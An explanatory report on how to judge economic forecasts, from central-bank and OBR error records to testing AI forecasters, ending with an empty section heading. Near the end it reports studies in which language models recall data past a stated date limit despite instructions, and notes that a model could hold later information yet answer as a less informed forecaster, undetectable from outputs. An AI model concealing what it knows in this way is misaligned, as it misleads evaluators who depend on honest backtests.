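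The standard error measures how much the average would vary by chance. If the two forecasters are equally accurate and the record is long, DM will fall outside −1.96 to +1.96 about 5% of the time.

Real records are often too short for that cut-off. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2025) tested the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014–23 in two halves of 20 quarters each. Because each half had so few observations, she used a stricter cut-off of 2.57. The Bank's forecasts were more accurate than those of the random walk and the autoregression in nearly every comparison, but many of the differences were too small to rule out luck.

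In the second half, which included the inflation surge, the result also depended on the penalty for errors. The Bank's forecasts significantly beat the random walk at every horizon when errors were measured by their absolute size, but squaring the errors let a few very large misses dominate the comparison and made it much less conclusive. A reviewer should therefore choose the penalty before seeing the results, or report several.

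### Do the errors fall on one side?

Bias is the average signed error. The reviewer divides it by its standard error to judge whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

From 2015 to 2019, wage growth averaged 0.8 points below the Bank of England's two-year-ahead forecasts. From 2022 to 2025, it averaged 3.1 points above them. Over the whole decade, it averaged 1.1 points above them, which is not close to the average for either period.

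The unemployment forecasts show a lasting fault more clearly. Over the decade, unemployment was lower than forecast at every horizon, by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office reported this bias in 2015, but it continued for another ten years.

An average error can also mislead when one huge shock dominates the period. The Bank's two-year-ahead inflation forecasts were too low by 1.6 points on average over the decade, entirely because of the post-Covid years. The benchmark models showed a similar pattern. Kanngiesser and Willems used the median error, which a few extreme quarters hardly affect, and found the inflation forecasts unbiased. Their sample also started earlier, so the use of the median may not explain the whole difference.

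Reviewers can find changes like the one in wages by recalculating the bias over a moving window, which Abiry and colleagues set at 16 quarters. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlapping windows lower that chance but don't eliminate the problem. A fluctuation test addresses it by setting a stricter cut-off for all the windows together. The wage forecasts for one and two years ahead still failed this test, because they were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low after it.

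### Could anyone have predicted the errors?

A forecast can be unbiased and still use information poorly. Suppose a system predicts growth of 1% in some years and 3% in equally many others. Growth averages 1.5% in the years when it predicted 1%, and 2.5% in the years when it predicted 3%. The system's average error is zero, but anyone could improve its forecasts by moving each one halfway towards 2%.

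The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression catches this fault by fitting a straight line through past forecasts and outturns:

outturn = a + b × forecast + remainder

If a forecast needs no correction, a is 0 and b is 1. In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the forecasts move twice as much as they should. The Bank's GDP forecasts failed this test at most horizons, but so did most of the benchmarks. Abiry and colleagues suggest that frequent revisions to GDP data may be the cause, in which case changing the model might not help.

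William Nordhaus proposed a test based on how forecasts change. The Bank forecasts each quarter thirteen times, from three years ahead to the quarter itself, and so revises its forecast twelve times. If it uses news fully as it arrives, each revision should reflect only new information, and earlier revisions should not predict later ones. The reviewer fits:

last revision = a + b₁ × previous revision + … + b₅ × fifth previous revision + remainder

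All five b coefficients should be zero. For unemployment they clearly were not, so the Bank was absorbing news too gradually. This fits the habit of making small changes that Stockton and Bernanke both criticised. The random walk and the autoregression also failed this test, though less badly, so part of the pattern probably comes from how unemployment itself moves.

A Blanchard-Leigh regression can help to find which economic link is wrong. Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh developed the method in 2013 to study IMF forecasts for the eurozone. Growth had fallen furthest short of forecast where the IMF expected the most austerity, which suggested that its fiscal multiplier was too low. To test the link from wages to inflation, the reviewer fits two lines:

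inflation error = a + β × forecast wage growth + remainder

actual wage growth = c + δ × forecast wage growth + remainder

The result is β ÷ δ. Dividing by δ corrects for wage forecasts that only partly come true. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, so each extra point of wage growth came with 0.25 points more inflation than the forecaster expected. A positive ratio suggests that the forecaster underestimates how strongly wages affect prices.

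Kanngiesser and Willems found this pattern in the Bank's forecasts two and three years ahead. (They subtract the outturn from the forecast, so their signs are reversed.) They also found that when the Bank forecast high unemployment, inflation later tended to be lower than the Bank expected. Either the Bank underestimated how much unemployment restrains inflation, or it overestimated the unemployment rate at which inflation is stable, but the test cannot show which.

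Controlling for energy prices or the exchange rate made little difference to the results. But extending the sample back to 1997 eliminated the wage finding and reversed the unemployment finding. The Bank of England treats such results as indicative, because they are sensitive to the period chosen and because a third variable can affect both sides of the regression.

Even so, the method could be useful for AI forecasters that contain no explicit number for such a link. If a system forecasts both wages and prices, a reviewer can use its errors to estimate whether it gets the link between them wrong.

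### How do reviewers score probabilities?

Many AI systems give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 3%. No single outcome can prove such a forecast wrong, but with many forecasts, a reviewer can check calibration by counting how many of the events given about a 70% chance happened. If the system is well calibrated, about 70% of them should have happened.

The Brier score measures the overall quality of probability forecasts. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

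The score also rewards honesty. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed benchmark for AI forecasters, give the short proof. If the true chance is q, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, but can make the first term zero by stating p = q. Exaggerating or hedging can only worsen the expected score.

A single score does not show what kind of fault a forecaster has. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into parts:

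Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the event's overall frequency, ō, and equals ō(1 − ō). To calculate the other two parts, the reviewer groups forecasts with similar probabilities. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and ō, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

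Suppose that a health department wants to know in which weeks flu patients will outnumber beds, and that this happens in 30 weeks out of 100. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Three systems might perform as follows:

| System | Stated probabilities | What happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every week | 30 shortages in 100 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
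| B | 10% in 60 weeks, 60% in 40 | 6 shortages in the 60, 24 in the 40 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| C | 0% in the same 60 weeks, 90% in the same 40 | As for B | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.192 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the department decide when to order beds. System C scores only slightly better than A, but it distinguishes high-risk weeks from low-risk weeks as well as B does. The department could fix C by reading its 0% as 10% and its 90% as 60%, while improving A would require better information.

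Weather forecasters have used this decomposition for decades, but according to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), people working in machine learning still routinely report only the total score. The same approach works for forecasts of quantities, and *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) applies it to squared errors.

### How many forecasts does a reviewer need?

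Suppose an AI system gives a range for inflation each quarter and its supplier claims that the outturn will fall inside the range 70% of the time. The true rate is 60%. A reviewer wants an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall (80% power), with only a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true. The standard approximation for the number of independent forecasts is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)²

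The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.898 and 0.412, which add up to 1.310. Squaring that gives 1.716, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 172 forecasts, or 43 years of quarterly ones. A reviewer who tests only for a rate below 70% still needs about 34 years.

Ten years of forecasts, 40 in all, would be far too few to reliably tell a system that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. The first would average 24 correct forecasts and the second 28, but chance alone typically moves either total by about three. A reviewer would detect the 10-point shortfall less than a third of the time. Detecting a smaller shortfall is much harder, with about 680 forecasts needed to tell 65% from 70%.

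All this assumes independent forecasts, but forecasts with overlapping horizons aren't independent. A forecast made in February for inflation over the next year shares nine months with one made in May, so an energy shock in September will cause errors in both. Coroneo found correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 between successive errors in the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts.

If each annual error is the sum of four equally variable quarterly surprises, successive errors share three of the four. The average of many such errors is then about as uncertain as the average of a quarter as many independent errors, so the Bank's 39 one-year-ahead inflation forecasts would count as only about ten independent ones. The overlap may affect hit rates less, but the 43 years would still be too few.

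Statistical corrections for overlap need data too. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that, when the sample is small, the variance estimate in the Diebold-Mariano test is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead. A variance cannot be negative, so the reviewer then needs another method.

Frequent replacement makes the problem worse for AI systems. If a supplier replaces a model every six months, each version will make two quarterly forecasts, and the supplier will retire it before the year-ahead outturn for either is known. The reviewer can pool the results of successive versions, but the record then describes how the public body chooses and runs its models, not any one model. The Bank's record has this weakness to some extent, because the Bank replaced its main model in 2011 and has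 changed others since. Abiry and colleagues warn that past performance may not be a good guide to the future.

Asking many short-term questions builds a record faster. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, issues about 500 questions for each forecast date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used a set dated 26 October 2025, and about 300 of the questions in such a set had outcomes by 10 April 2026. At one forecast per quarter, collecting that many outcomes would take more than 70 years. But questions asked on the same day can depend on the same news, so 300 outcomes contain less information than 300 independent ones. Skill at short-term questions may also not carry over to forecasting inflation three years ahead.

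It takes a long record to distinguish forecasters whose accuracy is similar. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than a prediction market's. An advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 tournament questions to test whether AI forecasters improve when they see one another's reasoning. For different models with different information, the study could reliably detect only a change of about 0.047 or more in its accuracy score, and the measured improvement was 0.022. A null result from a record that short does not show that two methods are equally good.

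### What if the benchmark has the same fault?

Comparing two forecasters removes the effect of luck they share, but it also hides any faults they have in common. If a public body's language model and three rival models all expect inflation to return to target too quickly, their RMSEs will be similar, and the reviewer may conclude that the period was simply hard to forecast.

Human forecasters have this problem too. Coroneo found almost no significant difference in accuracy between the Bank and about 30 professional forecasters, and noted that forecasters make similar mistakes even when they use different theories and methods. The Bank and the professionals may also have relied on the same market expectations of interest rates. This gives some support to Wadhwani's complaint that Bernanke had been too lenient, because similar accuracy among forecasters who think alike is weak evidence that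 nobody could have done better.

Language models may be even more alike, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

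When the errors of three equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it by 42%. But the correlation overstates how much the models share faults, because each error also depends on the outcome, which is the same for all of them. Three models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was the best possible answer each time.

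Models also share errors on questions that don't involve future events. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. In one data set, averaging 15 models did not reduce their bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

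The evidence from economic forecasts is more mixed. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) had four AI agents estimate official statistics shortly before publication. None beat the professional consensus on headline inflation, where the consensus was almost exact, but otherwise each agent had its own pattern of errors. Because the agents' errors differed, a second language model has some value as a benchmark, though it is a poor choice as the only one.

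An autoregression fitted to official data is a useful addition because it isn't trained on the text that the language models share. Reviewers should also compare the forecasts directly with outcomes, since tests for bias and calibration don't require another model. All three of Spiro's models overstated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and ranking them against one another would not have revealed this shared bias.

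## After one large miss, how is bad luck told from a bad model?

Testing forecasts for bias or efficiency requires a long record, which takes years to build, but people usually demand an explanation after a single large miss. A reviewer can still split that error into parts with different causes and ask whether the forecaster could have avoided each part.

### Splitting one error

A forecast depends on its inputs, D, and on the model, M, that turns them into a number. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, the MPC, writes this as F = f(D; M). A small change in the forecast is then:

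dF = f_D dD + f_M dM

The first term is the effect of changing the inputs and the second is the effect of changing the model. After a miss, a counterfactual rerun gives the reviewer a similar split:

forecast error = [f(actual inputs) − f(assumed inputs)] + [outturn − f(actual inputs)]

The rerun measures the first bracket, and the second is whatever the rerun leaves unexplained.

The invented central bank that forecast inflation of 2.5% and got 3.4% could change one thing at a time, as follows:

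| Step | Forecast after this step | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 2.5% | – |
| Add a sales tax rise announced in April | 2.6% | 0.1 (later policy) |
| Replace oil at $80 with oil at $100 | 3.1% | 0.5 (conditioning assumption) |
| Replace February's GDP data with the revised data | 3.2% | 0.1 (data revision) |
| Remove a staff judgement that wages would slow | 3.3% | 0.1 (human judgement) |
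| Compare with the outturn of 3.4% | – | 0.1 (remainder) |

A reviewer looks for signs of a faulty model in the error that remains after the rerun, but that error also includes the effect of any surprise left out of the rerun, such as a bad harvest. The remaining error can also be small because two faults cancelled out.

The order of the steps doesn't matter in a linear model, but it does in many AI systems because the effect of one input depends on the others. If firms pass on costs faster when inflation is already high, the oil price will account for more of the error when the reviewer adds the tax rise first. The reviewer should fix the order in advance or average over several orders.

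Data revisions can make up a large part of an error. The Bank of England checked its current-quarter forecasts of GDP growth since August 2021 against two versions of the data. The typical error was 0.5 percentage points against the first published figures and 1.4 points against the figures three years later, or the latest available. The forecasters had predicted the first published figures well, and it would be unfair to blame them for all of the later revisions.

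A single wrong conditioning assumption may be bad luck, but repeated errors from the same source are harder to excuse, even if that source is financial markets, because the forecaster could use a different one. Taylor points out that market interest rates have predicted actual rates very poorly in Britain and the US for at least 20 years, and that better model-based alternatives exist. He partly blames the use of market rates for the Bank's one-sided errors between February 2025 and February 2026, when it repeatedly had to revise its inflation forecasts down.

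### When inflation reached 11.1%

In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Instead, inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. It averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points more than the Bank had forecast.

Bank staff put the actual energy prices into the August 2021 forecast and reran it. The original forecast had assumed a wholesale gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% below the actual one. Energy accounted for about 4 points of the 8.2-point miss, including its effects on household bills, firms' costs and demand.

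Most of the rest came from the prices of other countries' exports, which had risen sharply amid supply chain problems after the pandemic. On the Bank's standard assumptions about how these prices affect prices in British shops, they contributed nearly 1 point. Staff estimate that they contributed another 2 points because firms passed on more of the increase than usual, and faster.

The Bank attributes all of this to global factors, which is a reasonable account of where the inflation came from. But the extra 2 points, unlike the gas price, reflect a fault in the models. Even if the forecasters had known in August 2021 what export prices would be, their standard assumptions would have added only 1 point to the forecast. The other 2 points arose because the models made the link between export prices and inflation too weak, so they belong in Taylor's second term. The fault may be excusable,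 since almost every firm faced higher costs at once and many products were scarce.

Conditioning assumptions explain much less of why inflation then stayed high. Since mid-2021, inflation has averaged nearly 2 points above the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts, and wage growth has also been higher than forecast. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, wholesale energy turned out cheaper than the Bank had assumed, which should have left inflation below forecast. If, for example, inflation is 2 points above forecast when cheaper energy should have put it 1 point below, other causes have to account for 3 points.

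Staff think that high inflation led workers to seek larger pay rises, which pushed prices up further. In a model that Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard developed for the US, and that economists adapted to Britain, these second-round effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. There may also have been lasting changes in how workers bargain or how firms set prices. The evidence is still thin because only five of the three-year-ahead forecasts from this period can be compared with outcomes so far.

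The OBR found and quantified a similar weakness in its own forecasts. In March 2022 it assumed that second-round effects would add 25% to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. After an evaluation in 2023, it concluded that the figure was closer to 50%. If energy directly adds 4 percentage points to inflation, that correction raises the inflation forecast by another point.

Human judgement made the Bank's errors smaller on average, because the MPC added some persistence to the models' inflation forecasts. The Bank doesn't say how much of the 8.2-point error came from judgement, but Abiry and colleagues write that staff now intend to record judgements more systematically.

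### Reruns rely on the model under suspicion

A rerun shows what a surprise does in the model, which may differ from what it did to the economy. Suppose inflation is 8 points above forecast and gas prices caused 6 of them. If the gas price adds only 4 points in the model, the rerun will leave 4 points unexplained, and the reviewer will at least know to keep looking. If it adds 8 points, the rerun will account for the whole miss, which will look like bad luck even though the model exaggerates the effect of gas prices.

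The Bank's estimate for energy comes from the improved 2025 version of COMPASS, so it shows what that model would have forecast with the right energy prices, not necessarily what the Bank would have forecast in 2021. Staff did use the 2021 models for a broader breakdown of the same error.

Abiry and colleagues ran a wider set of actual inputs through the newer COMPASS and explained 5.7 of the 8.2 points. Energy contributed 3.9 points, other world prices 1.9 and a weaker pound 0.4. The remaining inputs together must have subtracted about half a point. Depending on the method, world prices account for about 1, 2 or 3 points of broadly the same miss. Abiry and colleagues warn that such results are specific to the model and recommend using several models.

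A second model helps most if it works differently from the first. COMPASS attributes only a limited part of Britain's post-pandemic inflation to strong demand, while some recent research found that demand was a key cause across advanced economies. If that research is right about Britain, COMPASS may be attributing inflation to other shocks when it came from demand. Bank staff have also built a statistical model that estimates the probability of different kinds of shock. It gives a 74% probability that a fall in global demand hurt the British economy in the second quarter of 2024, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single precise split between shocks.

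Reruns can also treat an institution's own decisions as surprises. In August 2021 markets expected the Bank to raise interest rates by 0.45 percentage points, but it later raised them by 5.15 points. In COMPASS, this surprise lowered GDP by up to 2.3% by late 2024, relative to the forecast. The interest rate assumption was wrong, but the MPC raised rates largely because of the inflation it had failed to foresee. Counting the higher rates as separate bad luck would therefore use the inflation error to excuse part of the GDP error.

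The choice of model matters less over a few months. In February 2026 the Bank forecast inflation of 2.0% for April, but the actual rate was 2.8% after the conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. Taylor reports that energy explains almost all of the difference, mostly through things people buy directly, such as petrol. Wages had little time to respond, so the disputed part of the model hardly affected the error.

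### The missing £65 billion

In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the 2024-25 financial year. The outturn was £152 billion. The OBR splits such differences into four categories:

- Policy changes are measures announced after the forecast, at their first estimated cost.
- Economic factors are the effects of inflation, earnings, interest rates and the like differing from forecast.
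- Classification changes occur when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector.
- Fiscal forecasting differences are whatever remains.

The OBR reports spending and tax receipts separately. Subtracting the receipts from the spending gives the effect on borrowing, in billions of pounds:

| Category | Spending above forecast | Receipts above forecast | Effect on borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
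| Policy | 26 | 1 | +25 |
| Economy | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| Classification | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Remaining forecasting difference | 19 | −20 | +40 |
| Total | 64 | 0 | +65 |

The OBR's summary attributes much of the error to the lasting effects of the energy shock and to later increases in departmental spending. Both were important, but higher inflation and earnings raised tax receipts as well as spending, so the economy had almost no net effect on borrowing. The remainder accounts for about 60% of the error, and a reviewer would look there for problems with the method.

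Total receipts were almost exactly as forecast, but only because two errors of about £20 billion cancelled out, so checking the total alone would have missed both. The economy produced more tax than expected, mainly through higher earnings, while the OBR's methods overestimated how much tax a given economy would produce. The largest shortfalls were in corporation tax from small companies and in income tax paid through self-assessment.

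On the spending side, the remainder includes a £9 billion underestimate of the adjustments that turn the Treasury's figures into official national accounts. Another £4 billion or so arose because the OBR expected departments to leave more of their investment budgets unspent than they did. It had made the same mistake for the previous year, so this looks more like a faulty assumption than bad luck. But not all of the remainder comes from the model. It also reflects human judgement, and it includes data revisions because the OBR has no separate category for them. Statisticians made large revisions to local government spending, for instance.

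The "policy" category also needs care. The OBR has to base its forecasts on stated government policy, so it could not assume in March that ministers would spend more. Yet it describes much of the extra spending in the October 2024 budget as a response to existing pressures. After its own review, the OBR recommended that the Treasury share more information about risks to departmental budgets. That information might have reduced this part of the error, but a better economic model would not have.

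Even the split between the economy's contribution and the remainder depends on an assumption. Where the OBR has no more detailed method, it assumes that a 1% larger economy in cash terms brings in 1.1% more tax. If the true figure for some tax is 0.9%, the OBR will overstate the economy's contribution and blame its forecasting methods for the shortfall. For its July 2020 projections, the OBR had no consistent set of these assumptions, so it could not split the receipts error this way.

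The OBR's March 2023 forecast had missed the same outturn by almost the same amount, £66 billion, but for different reasons. Later policy added about £53 billion to borrowing, the economy reduced it by about £28 billion, and the remainder was about £39 billion. The totals alone would not show this difference. The similar remainders point to some lasting problems, but they are not independent evidence, because both forecasts were for the same year.

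### Is it a defence that everyone missed it?

Institutions often respond to a large miss by pointing out that other forecasters did no better. The OBR's comparison with the average outside forecast shows why a reviewer should check this for each variable:

| Forecast | Outturn | OBR | Outside average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing in 2024-25, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Borrowing in 2024-25, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
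| Inflation in 2024, two years ahead (%) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| GDP growth in 2024, two years ahead (%) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Nearly every forecaster underestimated borrowing, so the OBR can defend that miss by pointing out that others made it too. It can't defend its 2024 inflation forecast that way, because the average outside forecaster was almost exactly right while the OBR was 1.6 points too low. The OBR thinks it underestimated how long inflation would last, though some of the gap may be because the forecasts were made at different times and with different assumptions.

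The defence is stronger for the Bank's 2022 error. Central banks in several other European countries made larger errors, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain their research. Because central banks around the world made large, correlated errors, Bernanke inferred that global shocks had mattered more than anything particular to the Bank of England. He added that if poor methods or analysis had contributed, central banks in general shared those weaknesses.

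Because of that last point, the comparison mainly shows that the Bank's forecasting was not unusually bad. To decide whether forecasters could have done better, a reviewer needs to know what available information they failed to use.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank did have such information. They accept that unpredictable shocks explain part of the failure, but find that the Bank also reacted too slowly. Its one-period-ahead forecasts were repeatedly too low, by growing amounts. Castle and colleagues used these errors to estimate how the trend in inflation had changed, and produced much better forecasts than the Bank.

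Suppose a bank's last three forecasts were too low by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points. A common remedy, an intercept correction, adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the uncorrected model would be 2.0 points too low next time, adding 1.5 still leaves the forecast 0.5 points too low. Extending the trend in the errors adds the full 2.0 points. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, recommend quickly replacing intercept corrections with new trends of this kind.

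The method can overreact to a shock. If the shock ends and the original model would have been right next time, the intercept correction makes the forecast 1.5 points too high and the trend makes it 2.0 points too high. A full test would need to count false alarms in calmer years as well as successes in 2021–24. The method also couldn't have predicted in August 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine, so it is more useful for explaining why the Bank's errors lasted so long than for explaining the first one.

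Some evidence supports the charge that the Bank was slow. In August 2023, two years after the forecasts that began this run of errors, the MPC first said it expected second-round effects to fade more slowly than they had built up. Its judgements about persistence then reduced the errors, so making them earlier would probably have helped. The Economics Observatory also argues that a more agile Bank could have done more to adapt its models, though it grants that nobody can forecast unpredictable events.

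The Bank's good results against Coroneo's simple benchmarks count somewhat against this criticism, but those benchmarks do not detect new trends. A random walk, for instance, assumes that inflation will stop rising. The Bank could beat them and still have ignored a useful warning. INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* presents the approach as a complement to the Bank's existing models, which seems sensible.

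### Why reviews held only after disasters mislead

Suppose that two AI systems estimate the risk of a crisis in each of 100 cases, and that five crises happen. System A always says 5% and System B always says 60%. Their Brier scores, for which lower is better, are:

| Cases reviewed | System A (always 5%) | System B (always 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.0475 | 0.35 |
| The 5 crises | 0.9025 | 0.16 |
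| The 95 other cases | 0.0025 | 0.36 |

System A is much better over the full record, though it doesn't distinguish between cases. But if officials review the systems only after a crisis, nobody counts System B's 95 false alarms, so System B looks far better, and a government that used such reviews to choose its supplier would buy the worse system.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed that it affects even a perfect forecaster. In the paper's simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part exactly. The "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But in roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average squared error of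 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

Even a perfect forecast tends to fall short of an extreme outcome, because such outcomes usually need extreme noise, which nobody can predict. In this simulation, noise makes up two thirds of the variance, so the perfect forecast is on average only a third of the outcome. When the outcome is 3, for example, the perfect forecast is 1 on average. A reviewer who looked only at such cases would conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious.

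Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives an everyday example. A shop can't sell fewer than zero of an item, so when an item doesn't sell, any forecast above zero was too high, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, items forecast to sell two should sell about two on average.

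People who fail to warn of a disaster can face prosecution. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's highest court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Forecasters who expect to be tried only when they miss a disaster have a strong reason to exaggerate every risk.

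Public bodies can pay special attention to disasters without creating this incentive. Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give more weight to extreme values but apply to every case. For example, a central bank could ask its AI system each quarter for the probability that inflation will exceed 5%, and score every answer, whether or not inflation exceeds that level. A review called after a disaster can still trace what went wrong in that case by rerunning the system and checking the data. But before the reviewers decide that the system underestimates danger, they should examine all the other times it gave a similar probability, including those when no disaster followed.

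## Why is an AI forecaster hard to test again after the fact?

Bank of England staff could rerun their August 2021 forecast because they still had the models behind it. Economists test most statistical models in a similar way, using a backtest, which shows how a model would have performed on past dates. For example, they fit a model to data up to the end of 2018, use it to forecast 2019, compare the forecast with the actual figures, then move the end date forward and repeat. This works because the tester controls the data, so a model fitted to figures up to 2018 contains no information about 2019.

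An ordinary language model is hard to test again on past events because its training text may describe what happened. Its developer trains it on text collected up to a date called the training cut-off, including years of news reports, official statistics and economists' post-mortems. If the cut-off is in late 2023, a model asked to "forecast" 2022 inflation from the standpoint of 2021 was probably trained on text that contained the answer. This can make the model look better at forecasting than it is, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. To limit the model to text from before 2021, somebody would have to train a new one.

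### The Czech National Bank's experiment

The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, an article from 2025, describes a backtest of two language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2. (The bank's machine-learning model for GDP is a separate project.) For each quarter from the start of 2019, staff told the models to assume that they stood at that date "with no access to any later information" and to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead. Staff could compare 19 of these forecasts with outturns. The table gives the root mean square errors in percentage points:

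| Quarters forecast | o1 | Grok 2 | Market analysts | Bank's core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (2020 Q1–2024 Q3) | 5.28 | 6.19 | 6.63 | 5.48 |
| Stable inflation (2020 Q1–2021 Q1) | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| High inflation (2021 Q2–2023 Q1) | 7.94 | 9.05 | 9.99 | 8.41 |
| Return to target (2023 Q2–2024 Q3) | 1.81 | 3.45 | 2.31 | 0.50 |

On these figures, o1 beat both the analysts and the bank's own model, and the bank suggested that o1 could serve as an early indicator of rising inflation. But o1 and Grok 2 came out in 2024, when the inflation surge had been in the news for years. The analysts, by contrast, had made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. The bank did not report either model's training cut-off, so readers can't tell which of the 19 quarters, if any, fell after the cut-offs.

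o1's errors were too large for it to have been simply reciting official statistics, which would have put its error close to zero. But a small leak would be enough to explain its lead. If o1 had started from the analysts' forecasts and moved each one a fifth of the way towards the actual figure, its error would have been about 5.3. Starting from the core model's forecasts, it would have needed to move only 4% of the way. The eight quarters of high inflation account for about 95% of o1's squared error, and the core model was more accurate in both of the other periods. The overall ranking therefore depends on a single episode, which was also the one journalists and economists wrote about most.

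The bank noted that Grok 2's forecasts differed from the analysts', which might suggest that the model had not "secretly" drawn on them. This is weak evidence, because a model could blend the analysts' forecasts with later information and match neither. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that comparisons with human forecasters can become circular when the human forecasts are in a model's training text.

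The bank presented this as a first demonstration and drew no firm conclusions. It acknowledged that the models are black boxes, that their answers are partly random and that they are less reliable on data from outside their training set. The last limitation matters most to a central bank, because every real forecast concerns such data.

### How much economic data can a model reproduce?

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could recall economic statistics, giving it only the name of a statistic and a date and asking for the value. Its answers for US inflation were off by an average of 0.04 percentage points for the 405 months before its training cut-off in October 2023, and by 0.38 points for the 17 months after. The average error rose from 0.03 to 0.26 points for unemployment and from 0.15 to 0.95 points for quarterly GDP growth.

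They also tested whether an instruction could block this recall. They told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. When the restriction appeared only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98% of later ones. When the user's message repeated the restriction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was much less accurate on the rest.

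That second result looks as if the model followed its instructions, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can confirm this from the answers alone. An accurate backtest forecast could come from skill or memory, and an inaccurate one could come from a model that didn't use the later information or from one that still had it but answered as a less informed forecaster would. These explanations predict the same output, so collecting more answers doesn't help. The proof also covers models that a developer has retrained to "forget" a period, unless someone can inspect what changed inside them.

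In *Total Recall?*, Federal Reserve economists Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US statistics. Its GDP growth figures blended the first published number with later revisions, whichever they asked for. A model like this can't be judged on the data as it stood in February, because it has never stored that version separately. Telling the model to forecast as if at a past date reduced its accuracy only modestly compared with letting it use all its information. It also often treated statistics as published before their actual release dates.

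### Can a model obey a date limit?

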